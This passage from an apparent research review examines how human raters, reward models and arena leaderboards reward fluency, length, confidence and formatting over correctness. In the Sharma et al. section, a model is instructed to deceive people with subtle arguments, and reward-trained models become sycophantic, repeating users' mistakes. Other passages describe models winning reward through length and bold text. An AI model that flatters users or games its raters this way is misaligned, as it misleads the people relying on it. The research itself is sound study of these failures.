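In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people choose directly between fluent wrong answers and clumsy correct ones. They took 40 general questions that need no expertise and had GPT-4 answer each in six ways. One answer was correct and well written. Three contained factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major). The other two were correct but contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each answer had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50, and the researchers edited those that did not follow the instructions given to GPT-4.

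The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer to the same question gave sound advice, such as "get with plenty sleep".

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers side by side, picking the better one or calling a tie. They made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pairing in both orders, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting each verdict. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same comparisons. An ordinary reader could tell the coffee advice was bad without looking anything up, but the minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, which would often take a search to catch.

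Wu and Aji summarized the choices as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. These are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The ratings imply that the fluent 100-word answer with several major errors would win the following shares of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win:

| Correct answer on the other side | Crowdworkers | Experts |
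|---|---|---|
| 100 words, well written | 41% | 17% |
| 100 words, spelling mistakes | 48% | 20% |
| 100 words, grammatical mistakes | 51% | 22% |
| 50 words, well written | 58% | 31% |
| 50 words, grammatical mistakes | 65% | 55% |

Crowdworkers chose the absurd advice about as often as sound advice in broken English, and more often than sound advice that was brief. Experts usually chose the correct answer, except when it was both short and ungrammatical. That exception is uncertain because the expert sample contained as few as 28 comparisons for some types of answer.

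Experts did no better than crowdworkers when the errors were small. By the same calculation, a fluent 100-word answer with one minor error would beat a well-written, correct 50-word answer in 65% of comparisons in both groups. A reader could reasonably prefer a fuller answer even if it contains one invented name, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake.

Among crowdworkers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by between 72 and 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by 66 points in a long answer and 33 in a short one. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would produce, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. But random clicking would pull all the ratings together, and it wouldn't favour longer answers.

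Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately. Crowdworkers still rated the short correct answers (963) and the short answers with major errors (955) almost the same. This suggests that they hadn't noticed the errors or hadn't looked for them, since a rater who excused an error because the answer was well written would still have rated that answer lower on accuracy.

The results were better when raters had time and tools. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programmers rated the two answers to each question in turn, then chose between them. They could run the code and consult documentation, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each got through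 about five questions in 20 minutes, producing 56 pairs of ratings in total.

The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it contained an error in 77% of cases. That share is high partly because of the questions the researchers chose. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight contained errors, so about 62% of its preferred answers would have been wrong if correctness had made no difference. If the programmers saw all eight questions equally often, they preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers in about 43% of the comparisons that included one, which is less than half but still a lot. This figure is rough because there were so few comparisons.

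The programmers failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect. When Kabir and colleagues asked them why, seven of the twelve mentioned the logical explanations and readable solutions. Four said they had compared the two answers to see which made more sense, which someone who sees only one answer can't do. The researchers gave all the answers the same fonts and code formatting, which removed some visual cues but not differences in tone or structure. Participants also identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so their opinions about ChatGPT could have influenced their choices.

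In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), 30 developers who weren't told the source of each answer marked ChatGPT's answers correct 231 times and Stack Overflow's 206 times. They were also unsure about ChatGPT's answers less often. These counts record the developers' opinions, so they can't show whether ChatGPT's answers were more correct or merely easier to believe.

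Length has mixed effects when people judge one answer at a time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) report that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. But *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which varied both the length and the correctness of answers, found that people judged medium-length answers more accurately than short ones, with no comparable gain for long answers. Very short answers may give readers too little to check.

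### Answers that admit doubt

Hedging can also make an answer clumsy. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied phrases such as "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" in a trivia game about the capitals of obscure countries. In the first version, 25 people saw each question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on the reply about 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain ("The answer is"), and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

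People in this game judged one reply at a time and could not check it, so the game measures only their trust in the wording. They trusted the AI no more when it boasted than when it stated its answer plainly.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in human preference data, which do record choices between pairs. Across four public datasets, one of them synthetic, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, plain answers did better than either hedged or confident ones. A reward model trained on these datasets gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to confident ones and −1.86 to hedged ones.

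Zhou and colleagues describe this as a bias against uncertainty. It could equally be a reasonable habit, because in their tests of nine models, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and answers that expressed doubt 32% of the time. A rater who knew nothing else about the answers would choose the correct one more often by avoiding hedges. The habit misleads raters when the hedged answer is the correct one, but the datasets don't record which answers were correct, so we can't tell how often that happened.

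Later versions of the game gave feedback after every question, and players quickly learned how far to trust the AI's wording. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group got five confident wrong answers from the AI in the first 20 questions and relied on them 73% of the time. Even after the AI's wording became reliable again, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time.

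More recent work suggests that hedges can help people judge answers, but can also make them less likely to accept correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people read an AI's message and judged whether the AI had placed a puzzle piece correctly. Hedged wording lowered the AI's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and the share of correct moves that people accepted from 79.0% to 73.7%. Yet people told right moves from wrong ones better than when the AI's message was generic, and seeing the puzzle board brought a similar improvement. When a threshold on the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people accepted only 60.1% of correct moves and didn't improve similarly at telling right from wrong. Adding descriptive detail without hedges left acceptance of correct moves almost unchanged, at 78.6%.

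General warnings seem to have less effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions. They found the advice credible in every condition, with an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5.

The wording of a correction can also weaken it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked English, German and Chinese speakers to rate a false statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to it. Some responses contradicted the statement only indirectly, or mixed the correction with agreement. How much people's ratings improved depended on how the model had responded. As in the trivia game, participants saw one response rather than choosing between two.

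### Why a smooth answer might seem right

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, apparently because they mistake that ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign of truth. This would explain why raters might find a grammatical answer more credible than a garbled one with the same content. However, none of these experiments measured processing fluency, and the short answers in Wu and Aji's study did badly although they were presumably easy to read.

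Hosking and colleagues suggest that part of the effect arises because paid annotators look for ways to make the work easier, and judging grammar or vocabulary takes less effort than checking a fact. They also cite studies of speech in which listeners judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by accent and manner, and one finding that people consider non-native speakers less credible.

Confidence can work as a cue in the same way. People who sound sure often know the answer, so a listener who can't check it may reasonably treat confidence as a sign of competence. The cue fails when a speaker sounds equally sure of everything. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their confidence in their own answers rose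 twice as much, from 69% to 85%.

People don't always defer to confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive, at five levels of confidence. They wrongly rejected the AI's confident accusations of lying. Confidence may therefore carry less weight when an answer says something people are reluctant to believe.

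## Audits of preference datasets and the reward models trained on them

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or altered answers and then watched people judge them. An audit instead examines the choices raters already made in a training pipeline and the scores from a reward model trained on those choices. Auditors mostly use regression and comparisons of matched answers.

To run a regression, the auditor lists features on which two answers can differ, such as length, tone and truthfulness, and records which answer has more of each. The regression then finds the weights that best predict the winner. Each weight estimates how much a feature helps an answer win when the other listed features are equal. This works on thousands of real comparisons, but anything missing from the list, such as how careful the writer was, can distort the weights.

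Auditors can also give a reward model matched answers that differ in one feature, like those people judged in the experiments above, and check which version scores higher. Shapira and colleagues used a looser version of this method to test how reward models score agreement. Matching isolates a feature well, but it can't show how often that feature decides a real comparison, where the answers differ in many ways at once.

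### Features that predict raters' choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a regression on 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers for Anthropic chose between two assistant replies. For each of 23 features, GPT-4 labelled which reply had more of it or marked the two as equal.

The regression, which uses a short list of plain features, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is about as accurate, at about 72%.

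Even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of winning by only about six percentage points when other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also increased an answer's chance of winning.

Six points would move an even contest to 56%. In the worked example, a 56% preference for wrong answers was enough for them to dominate the policy's output under strong optimization.

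The label for matching a user's preferences doesn't always indicate sycophancy, since it also applies when a vegetarian asks for vegetarian recipes and gets them. The truthfulness labels come from GPT-4 rather than from gold labels, so errors that GPT-4 missed could be labeled as true. The regression therefore shows that raters reward what GPT-4 labels as true, but it can't show whether they notice a well-hidden falsehood, which is the case that matters here.

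A cruder audit counts features among winning and losing answers without controlling for other differences between them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 50,000 votes from Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, so when only one answer had bold text, that answer won at least 63% of the time. In a separate collection of verdicts by GPT-4, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%, so the answer with bold text won at least 72% of such comparisons. Winning answers on Arena were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160.

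### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also compared false answers directly with true ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they compared a sycophantic reply with a correction.

The researchers produced the sycophantic replies by instructing a model to "deceive and fool humans" with subtle arguments that would be hard to detect. To approximate what a very capable sycophantic model might write, they drew 4,096 such replies for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The model that wrote these replies also wrote the explained corrections, but without any such selection.

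Crowdworkers made 1,330 comparisons between the sycophantic replies and the explained corrections, five for each misconception, under instructions not to check facts elsewhere. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. The paper presents these rates only in a chart. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no ego to protect. When they chose the sycophantic reply, they presumably found its argument convincing or already believed the misconception.

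The paper reports that the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that included an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but they lost to it 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The 95% figure comes from comparing a polished falsehood with a bare denial, which is about as clumsy as a correct answer can be. A bare denial also teaches the user nothing, so a reward model could score it low for being unhelpful. The 45% figure is more worrying because both replies gave reasons. But the researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true, and the hardest group includes claims that well-informed people could disagree about, such as "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking".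 Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true, and those are most likely to be in the hardest group.

They then tested this reward model by using it to select answers. On the hardest misconceptions, when it picked the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to deceive, its pick was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever one exists, would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. Averaged over all the misconceptions, though, selecting with Claude 2's reward model made the answers more truthful.

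The results for ordinary prompts were mixed too. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat the user's mistakes. When the same reward model was used for best-of-N sampling from a different policy, the model repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

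*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models for one kind of sycophancy, in which a model drops its stated answer when the user objects. This behavior was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, and present in every model with further training. That further training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimization, so the contrast doesn't by itself show that raters are responsible.

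### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues took replies with a given kind of formatting and removed only that formatting, making 200 matched pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. Four of the six open models they tested chose bold text in at least 95% of pairs, but one of the others chose it in only 37.5%.

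A win rate like 95% shows how consistently a reward model prefers a feature, not how strongly. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If bold text added 0.01 to every score, the bold version would win every matched pair, yet the bonus would almost never outweigh a factual error. People are less consistent, so a mild preference shows up as 55% or 60%. The 57% of verdicts that favoured markdown in the small test of annotators described earlier could therefore reflect a stronger preference than a reward model's 95%. A tiny bonus still matters in best-of-N sampling, which would always pick the bold version from drafts that are otherwise equal.

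Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatted answers. They began with a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs from which they had removed every example containing the formatting in question. They then added matched pairs in which the formatted version was always labelled the winner, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. The table gives the share of matched test pairs in which the formatted version scored higher.

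| Biased pairs added | Bold text wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% addition is at most about 500 pairs. After direct preference optimization on pairs labeled by biased reward models, the policy used more bold text and lists, although it had already used both often.

The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a strong preference from very few examples if nothing contradicts them. This could easily happen with a feature too rare or too new for a developer to have thought of checking. The experiment does not show that any dataset with 1% bad labels produces a badly biased reward model. The researchers had deleted all the other examples with bold text, so the added pairs were the model's only evidence about bold text, and they all pointed the same way. The pairs were also perfectly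 matched, which made the preference unusually easy to learn. In a real dataset, thousands of other pairs would bear on the same feature, and some would point the other way.

### Labels or learning

A reward model that favours long answers may accurately reflect the preferences of the raters it learned from, or it may give length more weight than they did.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the winner. Longer answers tended to get more votes, but the reward models' predictions tracked length more closely than the votes did. This gap shrank as the models grew and were trained on more data.

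What the model learned first helps explain this. Early in training, it predicted the winner in 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. With further training, the first figure stayed roughly level and the second slowly rose. Length is easy to detect and usually predicts the winner, so the model learned to use it almost at once, but it needed millions more examples to recognize when a short answer is better.

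A reward model can track length more closely than voters do without exaggerating their preference for it. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and the model can detect only length. Its best fit is to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. This matches the voters' overall preference exactly, but the model predicts that the longer answer will win every pair because it misses everything else the voters cared about. Training a policy on its scores would still be harmful, since the policy could earn more reward only by making answers longer.

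So both sources contribute. The labels supply the lean, and a weak model leaves out the considerations that kept it in check.

Wang and colleagues say that larger models overcome this initial bias, but their results support only a reduction, because those models' predictions were still more closely tied to length than the votes were. The improvement also appeared when the reward models were used to pick the best of 256 answers. Their picks got shorter with more training, and the largest model picked shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

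Scale also helped with fluent errors, up to a point. RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, includes a section that inserts factual errors into chat answers. Another test, OffsetBias, uses rejected answers that are well written but wrong or off topic. Performance on both improved steadily with more Stack Exchange data. The researchers then fine-tuned their models on three standard preference datasets, and for comparison also fine-tuned models that had skipped the Stack Exchange stage. After a statistical adjustment for style, the worse answer still scored higher in these shares of pairs:

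| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted factual errors (RM-Bench chat) | 17–22% | 14–21% |
| Well-written but wrong or off-topic answers (OffsetBias) | 13–21% | 10–17% |

Making the model ten times larger raised its score by only a few points. These tests were designed to expose errors in reward models, so the rates don't measure how often a fluent error wins on everyday prompts. They do show that a large reward model trained on millions of votes can still score a fluent error above a correct answer.

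Label quality also mattered. Wang and colleagues tested how much their models' predictions of other people's choices improved when they accounted for length and formatting. The improvement was substantial for Arena votes and GPT-4's verdicts, but very small for HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines and several people judged each answer. The researchers suggest that strict quality control explains the difference. If they're right, much of the influence of length and formatting on casual votes is avoidable.

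Training on human labels can weaken a reward model's existing preference for eloquence. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model, one with additional training on hh-rlhf. They regressed the scores on features labelled by a version of GPT-4. An eloquent answer scored 1.40 points more than an otherwise similar one before the additional training, but only 0.81 more afterwards. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before and raised it by 2.09 afterwards. The researchers also had another language model rewrite a sample of answers in a different tone. Shifts in eloquence had no significant effect on whether the scores still agreed with the raters, while shifts in positivity changed the odds of a new disagreement by only about an eighth. The audit wasn't designed to measure correctness, so its results don't show whether eloquence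 ever outweighed accuracy.

### When the reward model contradicts the rater

Revel and colleagues also found that the version trained on hh-rlhf scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had scored the rater's preferred answer higher, and the additional training reversed the order.

The rater's label, rather than the reward model, may be at fault here. The researchers used GPT-4 to label which answer was more helpful or harmless. The GPT-4 labels showed no difference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, they agreed with the rater 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model also did, but only 34% of the time when both versions disagreed with the rater. So in many of the supposed errors, GPT-4 and the reward model, which were trained separately, both disagreed with the rater. They could share a bias, and nobody established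 which answers were better.

People don't reproduce these labels very well either. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time. Participants matched the labels 56% of the time in a study by Wu and 59% of the time in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). Reward models do better, at 72% to 74%, which seems odd given that they learned from the same people.

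Averaging would explain how a reward model can predict a rater's choices better than another rater would, without having better judgement than any rater. Suppose one answer in every pair is more popular, and each rater independently picks it 72% of the time. Two raters then agree 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of the time, while a reward model that always scores the popular answer higher matches 72% of the labels. Training averages out individual raters' slips but not the habits they share.

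People don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. In some of the remaining cases, they may have switched to "about the same", which was also an option. The sample is tiny. The answers also differed mainly in how they used the participant's personal details, which is a matter of taste, so people may be more consistent when judging facts.

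Such wavering probably happens mostly on close calls, where it does the most damage. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset in two ways. Reversing the pairs with the largest score gaps changed 23% of a small reward model's preferences, while reversing those with the smallest gaps changed 40% and left almost no signal.

Part of the inconsistency may come from how people read. De Langis and colleagues had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what they read. They rarely skipped the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they later rejected. They most often reread the answer they ended up choosing.

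An error in the last paragraph is therefore more likely to escape notice than a clumsy first sentence. But stopping early is sensible if the opening is bad enough, and having to uncover the words with a mouse may have encouraged people to skip. De Langis and colleagues had no gold labels, so they couldn't test whether skipping led to wrong choices. They found that people who disagreed had read about as much of the text as people who agreed.

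Wu's study of choice blindness gives a reason to distrust raters' explanations of their choices, which developers could in principle use to separate a preference for the facts from a preference for the layout. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. On four of those pages, Wu secretly showed each person the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

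One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then showed them the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The swaps came after people chose, so they don't show that the choices were arbitrary. Some people probably noticed and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. But the justifications for swapped answers were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for unswapped answers, so a rater's note that an answer won because it was accurate is weak evidence that the rater checked its accuracy.

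## Votes in public arenas and feedback in deployed products

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. The site then reveals the names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards its public ranking. Arenas collect far more choices than any study of paid raters, on questions that people wanted answered. But they have no gold labels, because nobody records which answer was correct, so a vote for the bulleted answer about 1,001 counts only as a win for the model that wrote it.

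The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which here scores whole language models instead of single answers. Each language model gets a rating, β, and the log-odds that A beats B equal β_A − β_B. Two language models can have the same rating because both are usually right, or because one is usually right and the other is good at sounding right.

Voters also judge answers to their own prompts. This helps when they can test both answers, for instance by running two pieces of code, but hurts when they asked because they didn't know the answer. Shapira and colleagues expect raters' mistakes to do the most damage in the latter case.

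### Adding style to the rating

In August 2024, users of the site were puzzled that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above some of the best models of the day. The research group LMSYS, which had built the site under the name Chatbot Arena, suspected that presentation was part of the reason. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds presentation features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

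P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is the weight given to that feature. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. To get z, it divided the difference between the two answers' values for a feature by their sum, then rescaled the result. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference comes to 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

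A single regression estimates all the β's and γ's. Since every model has its own rating, the γ's depend largely on how votes between the same two models vary from one prompt to the next. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual for that matchup, length gets a positive γ.

LMSYS found that length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, which means an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of otherwise even contests. The coefficients were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for lists and bold text roughly tripled, because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

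Suppose model A's answers are always one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their contests. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Style control attributes 0.25 of this to length and the remaining 0.16 to other differences between the models, so A would win only 54% of contests at equal length.

Adjusting the real ratings this way lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th, while the top model stayed first.

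The adjustment is fair only if the extra length did not improve the answer. In the example, style control deducts the same 0.25 whether A's additional words were padding or a reasoning step that B skipped. LMSYS raised this problem itself, noting that answers with step-by-step reasoning are both longer and more likely to be right. It described the analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

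Style control can also remove too little, since it adjusts only for the features on its list. In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, tested whether sentiment mattered too by adding the number of emoji and the tone of each reply, which a language model rated on a five-step scale. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell under the new adjustment, while Claude 3.7 rose.

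However, tone is hard to separate from content. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena attributed this to prompts such as "Roast me", where an insult is the correct answer.

Style control has since become a routine part of the site's method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records an exception in August 2025, when the ranking of models that search the web reverted to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Style had different effects there, and the site wanted to study them first. (LMArena also publishes a "raw rank", but this is a model's position by score, not a ranking without style control.)

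Arena now uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a feature to its regression for each preference. The company effect might be a bias, as Arena assumes, or those models might continue a conversation more smoothly, but the regression would remove the advantage in either case.

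### Where presentation counts for more

Style influences votes more on some kinds of question than on others. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, applied style control to 30,000 contests in which Chatbot Arena users asked about an image. The coefficient for length was 0.46 for captions and 0.36 for creative writing, but 0.19 for homework problems and 0.20 for coding. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 61% of the time for captions and 55% for homework.

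The researchers suspect that both captions are usually acceptable, so users choose by style. Users marked both answers as bad in 11% of caption comparisons, compared with 31% for homework. If that explanation is right, presentation often breaks ties between adequate answers, which is the harmless form of the effect. But 0.19 is still above zero, and a longer homework solution may win because it shows more of the working or because it only appears to.

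Chou and colleagues also checked the voters against four doctoral students. On 100 contests that three of the students judged, users and students agreed 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. Ratings computed from a larger set of the students' choices correlated at 0.88 with those from users' votes. These results are evidence that casual voters choose much as more expert ones do, and Chou and colleagues take them as evidence that the votes are reliable. But the students were also stating preferences, so both groups could favour the same persuasive errors. Chou and colleagues state that their ranking measures preference, not factual accuracy.

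InternVL and Reka Flash fell many places in the rankings under style control. Both wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. The researchers raise the possibility of "preference hacking", in which a developer trains a model to write long or attractive answers because voters like them, but add that this isn't necessarily bad.

Citations bear more directly on correctness, because a reader can check whether the cited page supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on models that search the web, found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. This suggests that many users counted citations instead of opening them, which would let a model look well sourced by adding irrelevant ones. It doesn't establish that users chose false answers, since a claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant.

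### 137,000 French votes

The most detailed study so far of style in arena votes uses data from Compar:IA, a site the French government launched publicly in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?*, whose lead author works for the site, analyses 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. The main analysis covers 116 models and excludes three that had few votes. Users could chat for several turns before voting, and 11% of conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers reconstructed what each user had seen when they voted.

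The study measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well as length and formatting. A simple measure of variety divides the number of different words by the total, so "the cat saw the cat" scores three fifths. Longer texts repeat more words and so score lower. The study therefore calculated the ratio within a sliding window of 50 words and averaged the results, which makes the measure nearly independent of an answer's length.

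The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature raised the odds of winning. Every estimate accounts for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
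| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds mean a 54% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds mean a 53% chance. These effects are modest, similar in size to those Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's preference data, though strong optimization could still amplify them.

Nearly every estimate shrinks as the researchers add features, because long answers tend to contain bold text, headers and lists together. The last column uses somewhat fewer votes, but that doesn't explain the shrinkage, since the estimate for bold text on those same votes is 20.4% before the researchers add length and language. The regression splits the effect among features that tend to occur together, so the 1.7% for lists doesn't mean that voters are indifferent to them. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary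 variety changed the least.

Vocabulary variety had the larger effect, though it is harder to spot at a glance than bold text. The effect was still 11.7% when the researchers ignored common words such as articles and pronouns, and 13.3% when they ignored capitalized words as a rough way of excluding names. The effect might reflect eloquence, but voters might also be rewarding substance, because specific, technical answers say more and so use more distinct words.

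Increasing length by one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. One would expect this gap if many of the short answers were incomplete, but not if voters simply preferred longer answers.

These factors leave most of the voting unexplained. Using only the formatting features and the models' identities, the regression correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of the contests it was fitted to. Adding length and every measure of language raised that to 64.2%. The votes it gets wrong must depend on things it doesn't measure, including the quality of the answers.

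### Bold text in longer conversations

Bold text was much more weakly associated with winning in conversations of more than one turn. In the formatting model, it was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single turn and 7.4% higher odds after several. In the joint model, the increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. Headers followed the same pattern, but the association for vocabulary variety hardly changed, going from 16.2% to 13.7%.

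One explanation is that users rely on visible structure, such as bold text, until they have better evidence. They know little about either model after one answer, but after three they have seen whether each model follows instructions and how it responds to correction, so presentation may influence them less.

But only about 11% of the votes came after several turns, and users chose whether to continue. Those who did may have had harder problems, cared more about the answer or started with two answers that looked alike. The study tested one alternative explanation by letting the effect of formatting vary with the topic, and the difference remained. The two groups of users may still have differed in ways that a topic label doesn't capture.

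Longer conversations are also less common, at least on this site. Most of these users voted after one answer, and bold text has the most influence on those votes.

The association between bold text and winning was positive in all 14 topics the researchers examined. It was 64% for politics and government, 44% for law and 36% for health, against 22% across all topics on the same measure. This is concerning because few answers in these fields can be checked automatically, but the estimates for single topics are imprecise and their order may be partly chance. When the researchers used a list of keywords to sort prompts by task, bold text was associated with winning in requests for advice, summaries, explanations and code. For translation the estimate was negative, though too imprecise to rule out no effect. Voters may care about bold text only where emphasis is useful, which it rarely is in a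 translation.

### Adjusted rankings and measured capability

If style control removed a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers, because those tests don't depend on presentation the way votes do.

Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live ranking has its own style control, on by default, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

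Many readers will find the adjusted order more sensible, though *What Wins a Vote?* warns that this impression rests on what people already believed about the models. Some other results look less sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, while the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 4th.

The researchers compared three versions of the ranking with seven external measures of capability. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that a ranking and a measure put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

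| Measure | Models matched | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (regularly renewed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
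| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
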